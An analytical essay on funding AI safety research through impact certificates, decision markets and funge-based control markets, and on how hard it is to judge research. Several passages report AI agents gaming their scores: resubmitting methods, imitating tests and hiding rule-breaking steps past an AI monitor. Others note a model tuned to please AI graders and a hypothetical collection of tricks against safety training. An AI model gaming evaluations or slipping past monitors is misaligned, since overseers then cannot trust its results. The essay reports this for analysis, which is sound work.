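A project can be good even if its gain is small. Tarbell's outcome is likely even if this donor gives nothing, partly because other donors may step in. A donor also can't rank the projects by gain per dollar. AI Safety Camp gains 20 points per $100,000 and ControlAI about 3, but persuading 250 parliamentarians is a much bigger achievement than getting two groups to adopt something.

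An AI forecaster can also confuse what a decision would cause with what it would reveal. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model's estimate was 62% if the US passed a law pausing the training of advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The estimate was higher with a pause because the model assumed Congress would pass such a law only after a terrible shock, which would make a disaster more likely, not because it expected the pause to cause one.

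FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It says this works when one person is deciding soon, has supplied the relevant details and can't easily reverse the decision, as with most grants. Its evidence is that the forecaster's reasoning looks sensible. The outcomes of the 18 proposals won't all be known until the end of 2028.

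A donor who just asks an AI for advice avoids the problem that Chen and colleagues found, because an adviser with no bets has no reason to talk down the deception project. An AI trader that tries to make money has the same reason to talk it down as a human trader.

AI traders could add a lot of trading to a market but little new information. A thousand copies of one model that read the same web pages have little more information than a single copy, which the donor could query directly. FutureSearch's forecaster didn't contact any of the applicants, so it couldn't have accounted for an engineer's plan to leave unless somebody had written about it online.

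But people with private knowledge could trade with AI traders. A colleague who knows that the engineer is leaving could sell hacking shares to the AI traders without waiting for another person to read the proposal. The price would fall, and whoever funds the AI traders would pay for the news by covering the traders' losses.

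## Do these markets pay for harmful work?

The owners of an impact certificate can lose only what they paid for it, however much damage the project does. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) argued that investors could therefore make money from projects that everyone expects to do more harm than good. They thought launching impact markets was probably a mistake for now.

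### A good investment in a bad project

Suppose a researcher wants $20,000 to publish a collection of tricks that make AI models ignore their safety training. The collection has a 50% chance of mostly helping developers fix the weaknesses, which is worth $100,000, and a 50% chance of mostly helping criminals, who would do $200,000 of damage. The expected value is 0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $200,000 = −$50,000, before subtracting the $20,000.

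For example, a project might need $20,000 and be equally likely to go well or badly. If a retroactive funder will pay $100,000 if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly, the project's certificate is worth $50,000 on average. Investors who put up the $20,000 can expect a profit of $30,000.

| Project | Average value | Value of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A safe project certain to be worth $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
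| The collection of tricks | −$50,000 | $50,000 |
| The same, but with $2 million of possible damage | −$950,000 | $50,000 |

Investors will pay more for the tricks than for the safe project, even if the possible damage is ten times worse. This can happen even when everyone has the odds right. A grantmaker who agreed with the investors on every number would refuse to fund the tricks.

Astral Codex Ten gives a larger example. A $1 million project would cure malaria in Senegal, a benefit worth $5 million, but has a 25% chance of side effects that cost $100 million. On average, the project does $20 million more harm than good, yet its investors can expect to receive $3.75 million.

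One reader asked how this differs from investing in startups, since company shares can't fall below zero either. The law limits what shareholders can lose because otherwise people might fund too few new ideas. One answer was that a startup usually grows if it is useful and stops if it isn't, and the people it hurts can sue. Projects that do lasting damage even if nobody continues them, such as publishing a dangerous idea, are more worrying.

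### The most optimistic buyer

Funders also disagree about what a project is worth, and a certificate's price depends on the most that any of them will pay. One careless funder can therefore keep the price high even if nine careful funders refuse to buy.

Suppose a project would do $100,000 more harm than good, and ten funders estimate its value independently. Their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $100,000, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −$200,000 and zero. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is about $54,000, which is about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The chance that at least one funder thinks the project is worth having is 82% with ten funders and 16% with one.

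More funders make this worse. With a hundred, the highest estimate averages about $151,000. Funders who read the same reports make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the problem a little. If shared mistakes account for half the variance in their errors, the highest of ten estimates averages only about $9,000.

Ordinary grants have the same problem, often called the unilateralist's curse, because a single willing funder is enough for a project to go ahead. If at least five of the ten funders had to approve, the harmful project would go ahead only about 1% of the time. But that rule would also block a good project that only one or two people understand.

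Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think a market makes the problem much worse, because uncertainty about how projects will turn out then matters as well as disagreement among funders. A project that every funder would reject at the start may still find a buyer if it happens to go well. In the comments on the post, Ofer used OpenAI as an example, without claiming it had done more harm than good. Even if everyone had thought founding OpenAI was a mistake, investors who saw a 10% chance that someone would later pay $1 billion for its certificates could have bought them for $100 million.

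### Useful tools that speed up AI

A market for public goods has another problem with AI, because much of what makes AI more capable is a public good. Suppose a programmer releases free software that cuts the cost of training a language model by 20%. Universities, hospitals and safety researchers all use it, so a funder that rewards useful software, as Optimism does, would pay well for it.

AI companies would use the software too, and might build dangerous models sooner, leaving less time to learn how to make them safe. If this led to a disaster ten years later, the investors would have sold their certificates long before.

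A developer of a certificate market raised this worry on LessWrong in *Would (myopic) general public good producers significantly accelerate the development of AGI?* If the answer was yes, they might abandon the market or, more likely, try to make it respond to long-term harm. They first thought the answer was obviously yes. Their collaborators then pointed out that companies already seemed to be releasing the code and knowledge that AI needs, so more funding couldn't make much difference. But the developer realised that outsiders only see what companies release. If companies were also withholding a lot, a market that paid people to share it could speed up AI considerably.

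*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of AGI causing a catastrophe should need very strong reasons to speed up public progress towards it. It rejects the common excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work. That excuse is reasonable for a single piece of software that would otherwise have appeared a month later, but it is much weaker for a market that funds hundreds of such pieces.

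Another reader pointed out that people who want to advance AI can already start a company and raise money from investors. Ofer replied that a company needs something to sell, while an impact market could let someone profit just from publishing an important insight about how to build AGI.

### Paying only for good ideas

Dawn Drescher helped organise the 2022 contest that bought the impact of EA Forum posts. Drescher's group wanted funders to pay no more than a project turned out to be worth, and no more than people could reasonably have expected it to be worth beforehand. The collection of tricks had an expected value of −$50,000, so under this rule it would earn nothing even if it went well, and investors who knew this would stay away.

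Taken literally, this rule would also block good projects that are unlikely to succeed. The lie-detection project in the earlier example had a 10% chance of being worth $500,000, so its expected value was $50,000. If funders pay at most $50,000 when it succeeds, investors can expect at most $5,000 on average, so they won't provide the $30,000 it needs. Funders could instead use the earlier estimate only to decide whether the project qualifies, and pay the full $500,000 if it succeeds and the estimate was positive.

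But a pass mark is easier to get wrong. People tend to overestimate, in hindsight, how likely a success was. The collection of tricks has a positive expected value if its chance of going well is above two-thirds, so a funder who mistakes its 50% chance for 70% would pay the full $100,000. Under the stricter rule, the same funder would pay only $10,000, which is too little to attract investors.

Funders could avoid relying on hindsight by writing down an estimate before the work starts, but certificates were supposed to make that unnecessary. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this loses some of the benefit, but says that checking for possible harms is probably easier than predicting whether a project will work.

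The other difficulty is getting funders to follow the rule. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected some to prefer a simpler one, such as buying whatever they like. Investors in the collection of tricks would break even if they expected a 40% chance of finding such a buyer, because 40% × $50,000 = $20,000. So the rule can work even if a few funders ignore it, at least for expensive projects. If the tricks cost only $2,000 to publish, investors would need only a 4% chance to break even.

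A team could also get approval for something safe and add a risky part later. The organisers replied that a certificate covers only the work it describes. That works for a finished article, but a certificate for starting an organisation may not list everything the organisation will do. Drescher agreed that new organisations were a bad fit and wanted to sell certificates mainly for work like papers and articles.

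### Keeping dangerous projects out

Drescher's group ran its market on its own website, where it could hide or delete any certificate or shut down the market. It also offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee to vet projects. *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* said that the organisers of the 2024 market that opened alongside ACX Grants would remove projects that risked severe harm before investors saw them, and would encourage funders not to reward work that could have gone badly wrong. The announcement called AI safety an especially dangerous field for these markets and said that earlier markets had avoided it.

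Screening is probably the best protection for a small market, but it depends on people recognising which projects are dangerous. One of the 2022 organisers thought that an article about the future of nuclear war might be both the most valuable entry in their contest and the riskiest, since it could give somebody dangerous ideas.

Ofer believes that most work with a good chance of preventing a catastrophe also has a substantial chance of causing one, which would make screening very hard. Drescher found this view unusual, and could usually think of only a few ways a forum post could do harm. Other people could point out bad projects, but researchers seldom criticise one another's work in public, and warning about a dangerous experiment can draw attention to it.

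Strict screening may also send people to a less careful market. Drescher compared this to keeping stolen goods out of a bazaar. Once thieves prefer to sell elsewhere, the bazaar no longer affects how much they steal, so it needs only enough security to reach that point. Ofer replied that most people who joined a new impact market wouldn't otherwise be funding anything retroactively. A successful market could also inspire others to open their own, with or without similar screening.

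### Short sellers and the pot

A commenter on the 2022 post explained that short sellers won't bring down the price of a harmful project, though some readers had hoped they would, if the price already matches what the funder is expected to pay. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if they can buy them back for less. Suppose short sellers push the certificate for the collection of tricks down to $40,000. It will pay $50,000 on average, so they can expect to lose $10,000. The damage done by criminals doesn't affect their profits, just as it doesn't affect the investors'.

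Short sellers can do some good if they change the funder's mind. Someone who sells at $50,000 and then convinces the funder that the project was a terrible idea can buy the shares back for almost nothing. But they would make just as much from a false accusation if the funder believed it.

Drescher's group also designed a pooled fund called the pot. Investors would pay into the pot when they backed a project, and a panel of experts would use the money to buy certificates they approved of. The pot would grow with the market, so careful buyers would always have some money to spend.

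A careful buyer can't lower a certificate's price by refusing to buy it, however rich they are. Payments into the pot might do more good, because they make bad projects more expensive to back. For the collection of tricks, the payment would have to exceed $30,000 to remove the expected profit. Investors in good projects would also have to pay in and hope that the panel rewarded them, and some would probably look for a market that didn't charge them.

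### Paying for the damage

A commenter, Harsimony, suggested that everyone in a project should put down a deposit, which the funder can destroy if the project does more harm than good. Investors in the collection of tricks expect to make $30,000 and have a 50% chance of losing the deposit, so a deposit of more than $60,000 would deter them.

Deposits must be much larger to deter work that risks a rare disaster. Suppose a $20,000 virus study has a 99% chance of being worth $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage. On average it does about $900,000 more harm than good, but investors can expect to make $79,000. The deposit would have to be more than $7.9 million to deter them, and few people who invest in a $20,000 study have that much money.

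Other readers suggested insurance. An insurer would charge at least $1 million (1% × $100 million) to cover the virus study, so the study would never start. Insurers would forecast the damage, since they would lose money if they got it wrong, and a board of trusted evaluators would work out the actual damage after an accident. The researchers would have to buy the insurance before they began, because once the study had gone well there would be nothing left to insure. But many of them wouldn't yet be thinking about selling certificates at that point.

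Another reader worried that a market without deposits would take all the business. The reply was that charitable funders wouldn't buy there, so its certificates would be worthless. That seems right if all the funders care about the risks, but one funder who doesn't would be enough to give the certificates value.

Insurance and deposits seem useful for damage that somebody can afford to pay for. They can't do much about the worst risks from AI, such as human extinction, because no insurer could cover the loss and nobody would be left to make a claim.

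### Can a market price the risk?

Traders could instead forecast the danger before a project starts. The AI safety institute might sell shares that pay $1 if the project causes a serious accident within two years, and use the price to help decide whether to go ahead. This could work for accidents that people survive. But a share that pays $1 if everyone dies would sell for close to nothing however great the danger was, because no buyer would be alive to collect.

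Selling permits has a different problem. Suppose a government allowed only three large AI training runs a year and auctioned the right to do them. The limit might reduce the risk, but the permits would go to the companies that expected to make the most money, which might not be the most careful ones.

One participant in the 2022 discussion suggested turning certificates into debts after a catastrophe and letting the market estimate the risk, but then had second thoughts. People with extreme and mistaken views set prices until they go bankrupt. That may be acceptable for ordinary investments, but a mistake about a rare catastrophe may not show up until the catastrophe happens.

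### Don't grantmakers make mistakes too?

Drescher said the organisers had spent June 2021 to March 2022 thinking almost exclusively about what could go wrong. They agreed not to run another contest the following month, but compared giving up on impact markets to giving up on self-driving cars because someone can tamper with street signs.

The organisers argued that ordinary grantmakers also fund harmful projects by mistake, and that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already offer a reward for something dangerous. Prize contests have existed for a long time without routinely causing catastrophes. The organisers also doubted that many investors would put a lot of money into a project just because an unknown funder might like it someday.

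The comparison with grantmakers holds for excessive optimism, since ten grantmakers who make independent errors are just as likely as ten retroactive funders to include one who likes a bad project. But a grantmaker who correctly expects the collection of tricks to do $50,000 of harm has no reason to fund it, while an investor with the same expectation stands to gain $30,000.

Ofer also asked how funders would otherwise have spent the money. If they set aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years instead of spending it on grants, they give up projects they thought were good and get some they would have refused to fund. Ofer thinks the projects they would have refused are more likely than usual to be harmful. But grantmakers also miss or reject good projects because they don't have time to evaluate them properly, as Hazell described, and investors might find those. Whether a market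 does more good than harm depends on how many of its extra projects are good ones that grantmakers missed or rejected and how many are harmful, and nobody in the discussion had figures for either.

The trials so far provide little evidence about whether these markets pay for harmful work. Nobody seems to have made a fortune from a project that risked serious harm, but these were small markets with a few known funders, who could have refused to pay for one.

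Ofer and Cotton-Barratt pointed out that creating an impact market is a risky project. If the market succeeds, its founders might sell certificates for having created it, but if it does great harm, they won't have to pay for the damage. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted funders to pay for work on impact markets only in advance. The 2022 contest had already accepted entries about impact markets. Its organisers said, however, that they would never enter their own work in a contest they were judging, and they were willing to exclude the subject from later rounds.

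### Gambling with funge

A control market gives the most optimistic buyer less influence than a certificate market does, because the organisation adds up everyone's ratings. If nineteen of the institute's twenty stakeholders rate a harmful project 0 and one rates it 5, the actor earns only 5 funge. The owner of a certificate for the same project could profit by selling it to that one enthusiast, if the enthusiast were rich enough.

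But when the lowest rating is 0, the actor loses no more from a disaster than from a wasted quarter. Suppose G has a plan for the research team with a 70% chance of earning 100 funge and a 30% chance of causing a disaster and earning nothing. G expects to earn 70, so G can outbid A, who reliably earns 60. G's balance would be the same whether the disaster did $10,000 of damage or $10 million.

The institute could let stakeholders give ratings as low as −5, so that a disaster could cost 100 funge. If G could pay the full amount, the plan would earn 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average, and A would win the auction.

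However, G can't lose more funge than it has. If G starts with 100 and pays A's bid of 60, it can lose only the remaining 40 in a disaster. The plan then earns 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58 on average, slightly less than G paid. If G starts with 61, it can lose only 1 funge after paying, and the plan earns 69.7 on average, more than G paid. So the actors who are closest to losing their influence have the most to gain from a gamble. D was almost in that position after two bad quarters.

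The institute could require every winner to have at least 100 funge left after paying for control. That would make G's gamble unprofitable, but N, the talented newcomer, would have to borrow 160 funge to get started instead of 65.

Negative ratings also work only if stakeholders learn about the harm in time. If G's team released the software that makes AI models cheaper to train, it might get excellent ratings at the end of the quarter. By the time someone used the software to build a dangerous model, G could have spent the funge or left the institute. The people harmed by that model probably wouldn't have been stakeholders, so they couldn't have given G a low rating.

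## Can anyone judge research well enough for these markets to work?

Somebody has to tell good projects from harmful ones before a market can reward or penalise them. In a control market, stakeholders do this by rating each quarter's work. A retroactive funder does it when deciding what a certificate is worth. The organiser of a decision market does it in advance by choosing which measures will settle the bets, as Geodesic did with upvotes and citations. Even funders who only share costs need a way to decide whether to keep following last year's evaluators.

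Supporters of impact certificates argue that judging finished work is easier than predicting how it will turn out. This is true for clear successes like penicillin, but the value of most safety research is less clear, and several experiments suggest that experts often disagree about it.

### Nine grants, four years later

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six people who knew the field how much each of nine grants had turned out to be worth. The grants included about $430,000 for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford and $1.1 million for AI safety research at UC Berkeley.

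Participants estimated the value of grants in two ways. They compared grants in pairs, saying, for example, that one was worth 2 to 10 times as much as another. They also sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with a reference grant from its group, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. Each estimate was a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

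When the same person evaluated the same grant with two methods, the resulting ranges often didn't overlap. For the Oxford grant, this was true of two of the five people who used both methods. A market that relied on their estimates would have paid different amounts depending on which method it used.

After the participants had discussed the grants for an hour, their estimates mostly agreed, in that their ranges overlapped. But on a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100, the ranges for one grant included 48 to 90, −16 to 54, and 0.1 to 1,000. The last range overlaps with almost anything, and the person who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm.

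Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy, because the participants might have learned from one another or just given in to social pressure. One way to find out would be to compare their answers with those of a separate group.

### Ten minutes a proposal

Baig, Joren and Benton made that kind of comparison with research proposals in *TASTE* (2026). They had an AI model write 135 safety research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

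Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, whom that researcher hadn't spoken to. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

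Discussion seems to have helped only the researchers who felt very sure, and they made 65 of the 353 comparisons that followed. The rest did no better than chance. So even when people agree after a discussion, as Sempere's participants did, another group may still disagree.

In 17% of disagreements a researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% a researcher didn't know about earlier work, and in 6% both researchers found the text confusing. More time might fix these problems. But in another 44%, the researchers disagreed about what would work or what mattered. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. SFF's evaluators had about nine minutes per application in 2026.

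Baig and colleagues tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores. They estimated that other experts would agree with that researcher on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60%, which is only just distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The other models all scored close enough to 50% that their results could be due to chance.

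The models didn't discuss the proposals with anyone. After a reader objected, one of the researchers agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Some of the models' mistakes were basic. A model's estimate of which of two proposals was better could change by up to 25 percentage points when their order was swapped.

The experts' 77% applies to clear cases, but a funder is more likely to need help with close ones. It also measures whether experts like the same proposals, not whether those proposals would lead to useful research.

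### Two committees, one paper

Reviewers of finished papers do somewhat better. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees made different decisions on 23% of the papers. If each had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. But they rejected most papers, so much of their agreement was about weak ones. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

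The organisers had done the same with 170 papers in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) looked at papers from the whole 2014 conference and found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers didn't predict which ones other researchers would cite most. The reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than at spotting the best ones.

A control market can cope with some disagreement because it adds up many ratings. Suppose each of the AI safety institute's twenty stakeholders typically rates one point too high or too low. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by about √20 ≈ 4.5 funge. That is small compared with the 15-funge gap between A, who earned 60, and B, who expected 45. But if a slick presentation leads all twenty to rate one point too high, the total is off by 20, and adding more stakeholders doesn't help.

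Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about shared errors of this kind in safety research done by AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that even an AI that isn't trying to sabotage anything could produce convincing research with serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company might then release a dangerous model, confident that it was safe.

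### Research that comes with a score

Judging research is much easier when a computer can measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten problems that existing tests could measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get around safety training. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. For up to 48 hours, they repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score.

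On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one.

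The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from their scores and try again, while the people got one attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so some of it is luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and nobody had to judge whether their ideas sounded promising.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar advantage in designing experiments. Given a fixed problem and a way to score the answer, the best model matched the best human expert with less than half the computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on this test in November, but noted that critics see serious problems with it.

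### Working for the score

Rewarding a score also gives people a reason to raise it without doing better work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner caught their agents doing this in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a step that broke the rules. These are only the cases the researchers detected, and they happened despite many precautions. The agents couldn't see the test questions, a separate program did the scoring, and an AI monitor read the code before each run. The researchers also used three to five tests for each problem, because they had found that agents working towards a single test produced methods that didn't carry over to others.

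A stakeholder who reads a quarterly report has none of these protections. AI might make the problem worse if stakeholders use it to help with their ratings. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

Scoring people's work can do damage even if nobody cheats. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for test results, they have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. A bigger bonus makes this worse. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

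A control market can't easily follow this advice. If the institute paid every actor the same funge regardless of their ratings, the ratings would no longer affect who can win the next auction.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose one team can collect a large set of real lies told by AI models for $300,000, and another can use them to build a lie detector for $100,000. The detector would be worth $500,000, but neither team's work is worth anything without the other's.

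Each team can truthfully say that nothing would have worked without it, so each can claim credit for the whole $500,000. A funder who paid both claims would spend $1 million. An even split would give the first team $250,000, which is $50,000 less than its costs, so it wouldn't start. The project would fail even though it is worth $100,000 more than it costs. The funder could offer $350,000 and $150,000 instead, but only if it knew the teams' costs, and both teams have a reason to exaggerate them.

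The Shapley value is a standard way in economics to divide joint credit. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every possible order in which the contributors could join. Here it also gives each team half, so it doesn't solve the problem. Sempere didn't ask participants to estimate Shapley values because doing so is "a headache".

In his 2020 essay *When Hindsight Isn't 20/20*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth considers what to do when nobody can work out who deserves what, even afterwards. He imagines pirates who keep their gold in one chest until a storm mixes it up. Each pirate knows how much they had but might lie, so the captain has them write down their amounts in secret. If the amounts add up to the gold in the chest, each pirate gets what they wrote. Otherwise, the captain throws all the gold overboard. A pirate who expects the others to be honest can only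 lose by lying.

The institute could ask each team to write down its share of the credit, and pay nobody unless the shares add up to 100%. But researchers don't know their shares exactly. Two honest teams that each believe they did 55% of the work would both get nothing.

### Outbid before the results arrive

All of this is harder when research takes years to produce results. Suppose H wants the institute's research team to spend three years learning to detect lies from a model's internal activity. For eleven quarters, the team produces little except failed attempts and half-built tools. The stakeholders give it an average rating of 1.5, which pays 30 funge a quarter. In the twelfth quarter the method works, and everyone rates the team 5, which pays 100 funge.

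J would rather build a polished demonstration every quarter. In each one, a program catches a model in a lie, but the program works only on the conversations J has prepared. The stakeholders are impressed and give an average of 3, which pays 60 funge.

H and J both start with 100 funge. Each quarter, J bids 60 and H, who believes in the programme, bids everything. H wins the first quarter, pays 60, earns 30 and ends with 70. After the second quarter H has 40, so J's bid of 60 wins the third. H loses the team two and a half years before the method would have worked.

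H would have needed to start with 391 funge to stay in charge for all three years. The first eleven quarters would use up 330, leaving 61 to win the last auction. Even after the perfect rating, H would finish with only 101. To break even, H would need a final payment of 390 funge, but the highest possible payment is 100.

The stakeholders also can't distinguish H from the overconfident D, who deserved to be outbid, because the two have much the same record until H's method works. And if J takes over but lets H's researchers finish the programme, J collects the 100 funge.

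### What better judging would cost

The institute could auction the team every three years instead of every quarter. If it multiplied starting balances and ratings by twelve to match, H would have 1,200 funge and could expect to earn up to 1,200 from a single rating at the end. J would expect 720, so H could outbid J and finish the work. But D would also have twelve times as much funge and would again keep control for two terms, which would last six years instead of six months.

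Auditors could also examine some quarters at random. Suppose J would earn 45 funge from honest work, so the demonstrations bring in an extra 15. If auditors examine one quarter in four and always discover when a demonstration doesn't work on new conversations, a fine of more than 60 funge would make the demonstrations unprofitable. With one audit every ten quarters, the fine would have to be more than 150, which is more than J starts with. If each audit takes an expert four weeks, auditing one quarter in four takes about four weeks of expert time per team each year.

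The auditors would have to check facts, such as whether a result holds up on new data. If they only gave a second opinion, they would punish many honest people. At NeurIPS, the second committee would have rejected about half of what the first accepted. Audits also wouldn't save H, because an auditor could confirm that the half-built tools are real but not that the method will work two years later.

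Judging the work again after several years would help with that, and a rough version takes fairly little time. Sempere's experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, counting everyone's time. He estimated that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time evaluators could cover the 300 to 1,000 grants he guessed the effective altruism community makes each year. For important decisions, though, he recommended slower methods that trace how a project is supposed to have its effect. In a rough attempt at this for the Oxford group, he used single numbers and estimated that the group had reduced existential risk by about 0.08 percentage points. When he used ranges instead, he got 0.52, more than six times as much.

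H would also have to borrow against a late payment, because H runs out of funge after six months and the payment is years away. At 10% interest a quarter, the debt would more than triple in three years. The lender would also have to decide at the start whether H's programme was likely to work.

The institute could also use the market only for work with checkable results. Holmström and Milgrom similarly recommended putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure ones in another, so that a bonus for the first doesn't draw effort away from the second. J could compete to make models more resistant to known tricks, while H got a salary and three years to work.

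The drawback is that much of the most important work would stay outside the market. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants AI to take over more of the tasks that produce a number anyone can check, but points out that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Some questions are also hard to answer with a number, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models.

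Where good tests exist, the institute may not need an auction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents posted their methods and scores on a shared leaderboard, where other agents could copy and improve them. In a control market, A would have a reason to keep a good method secret from B.
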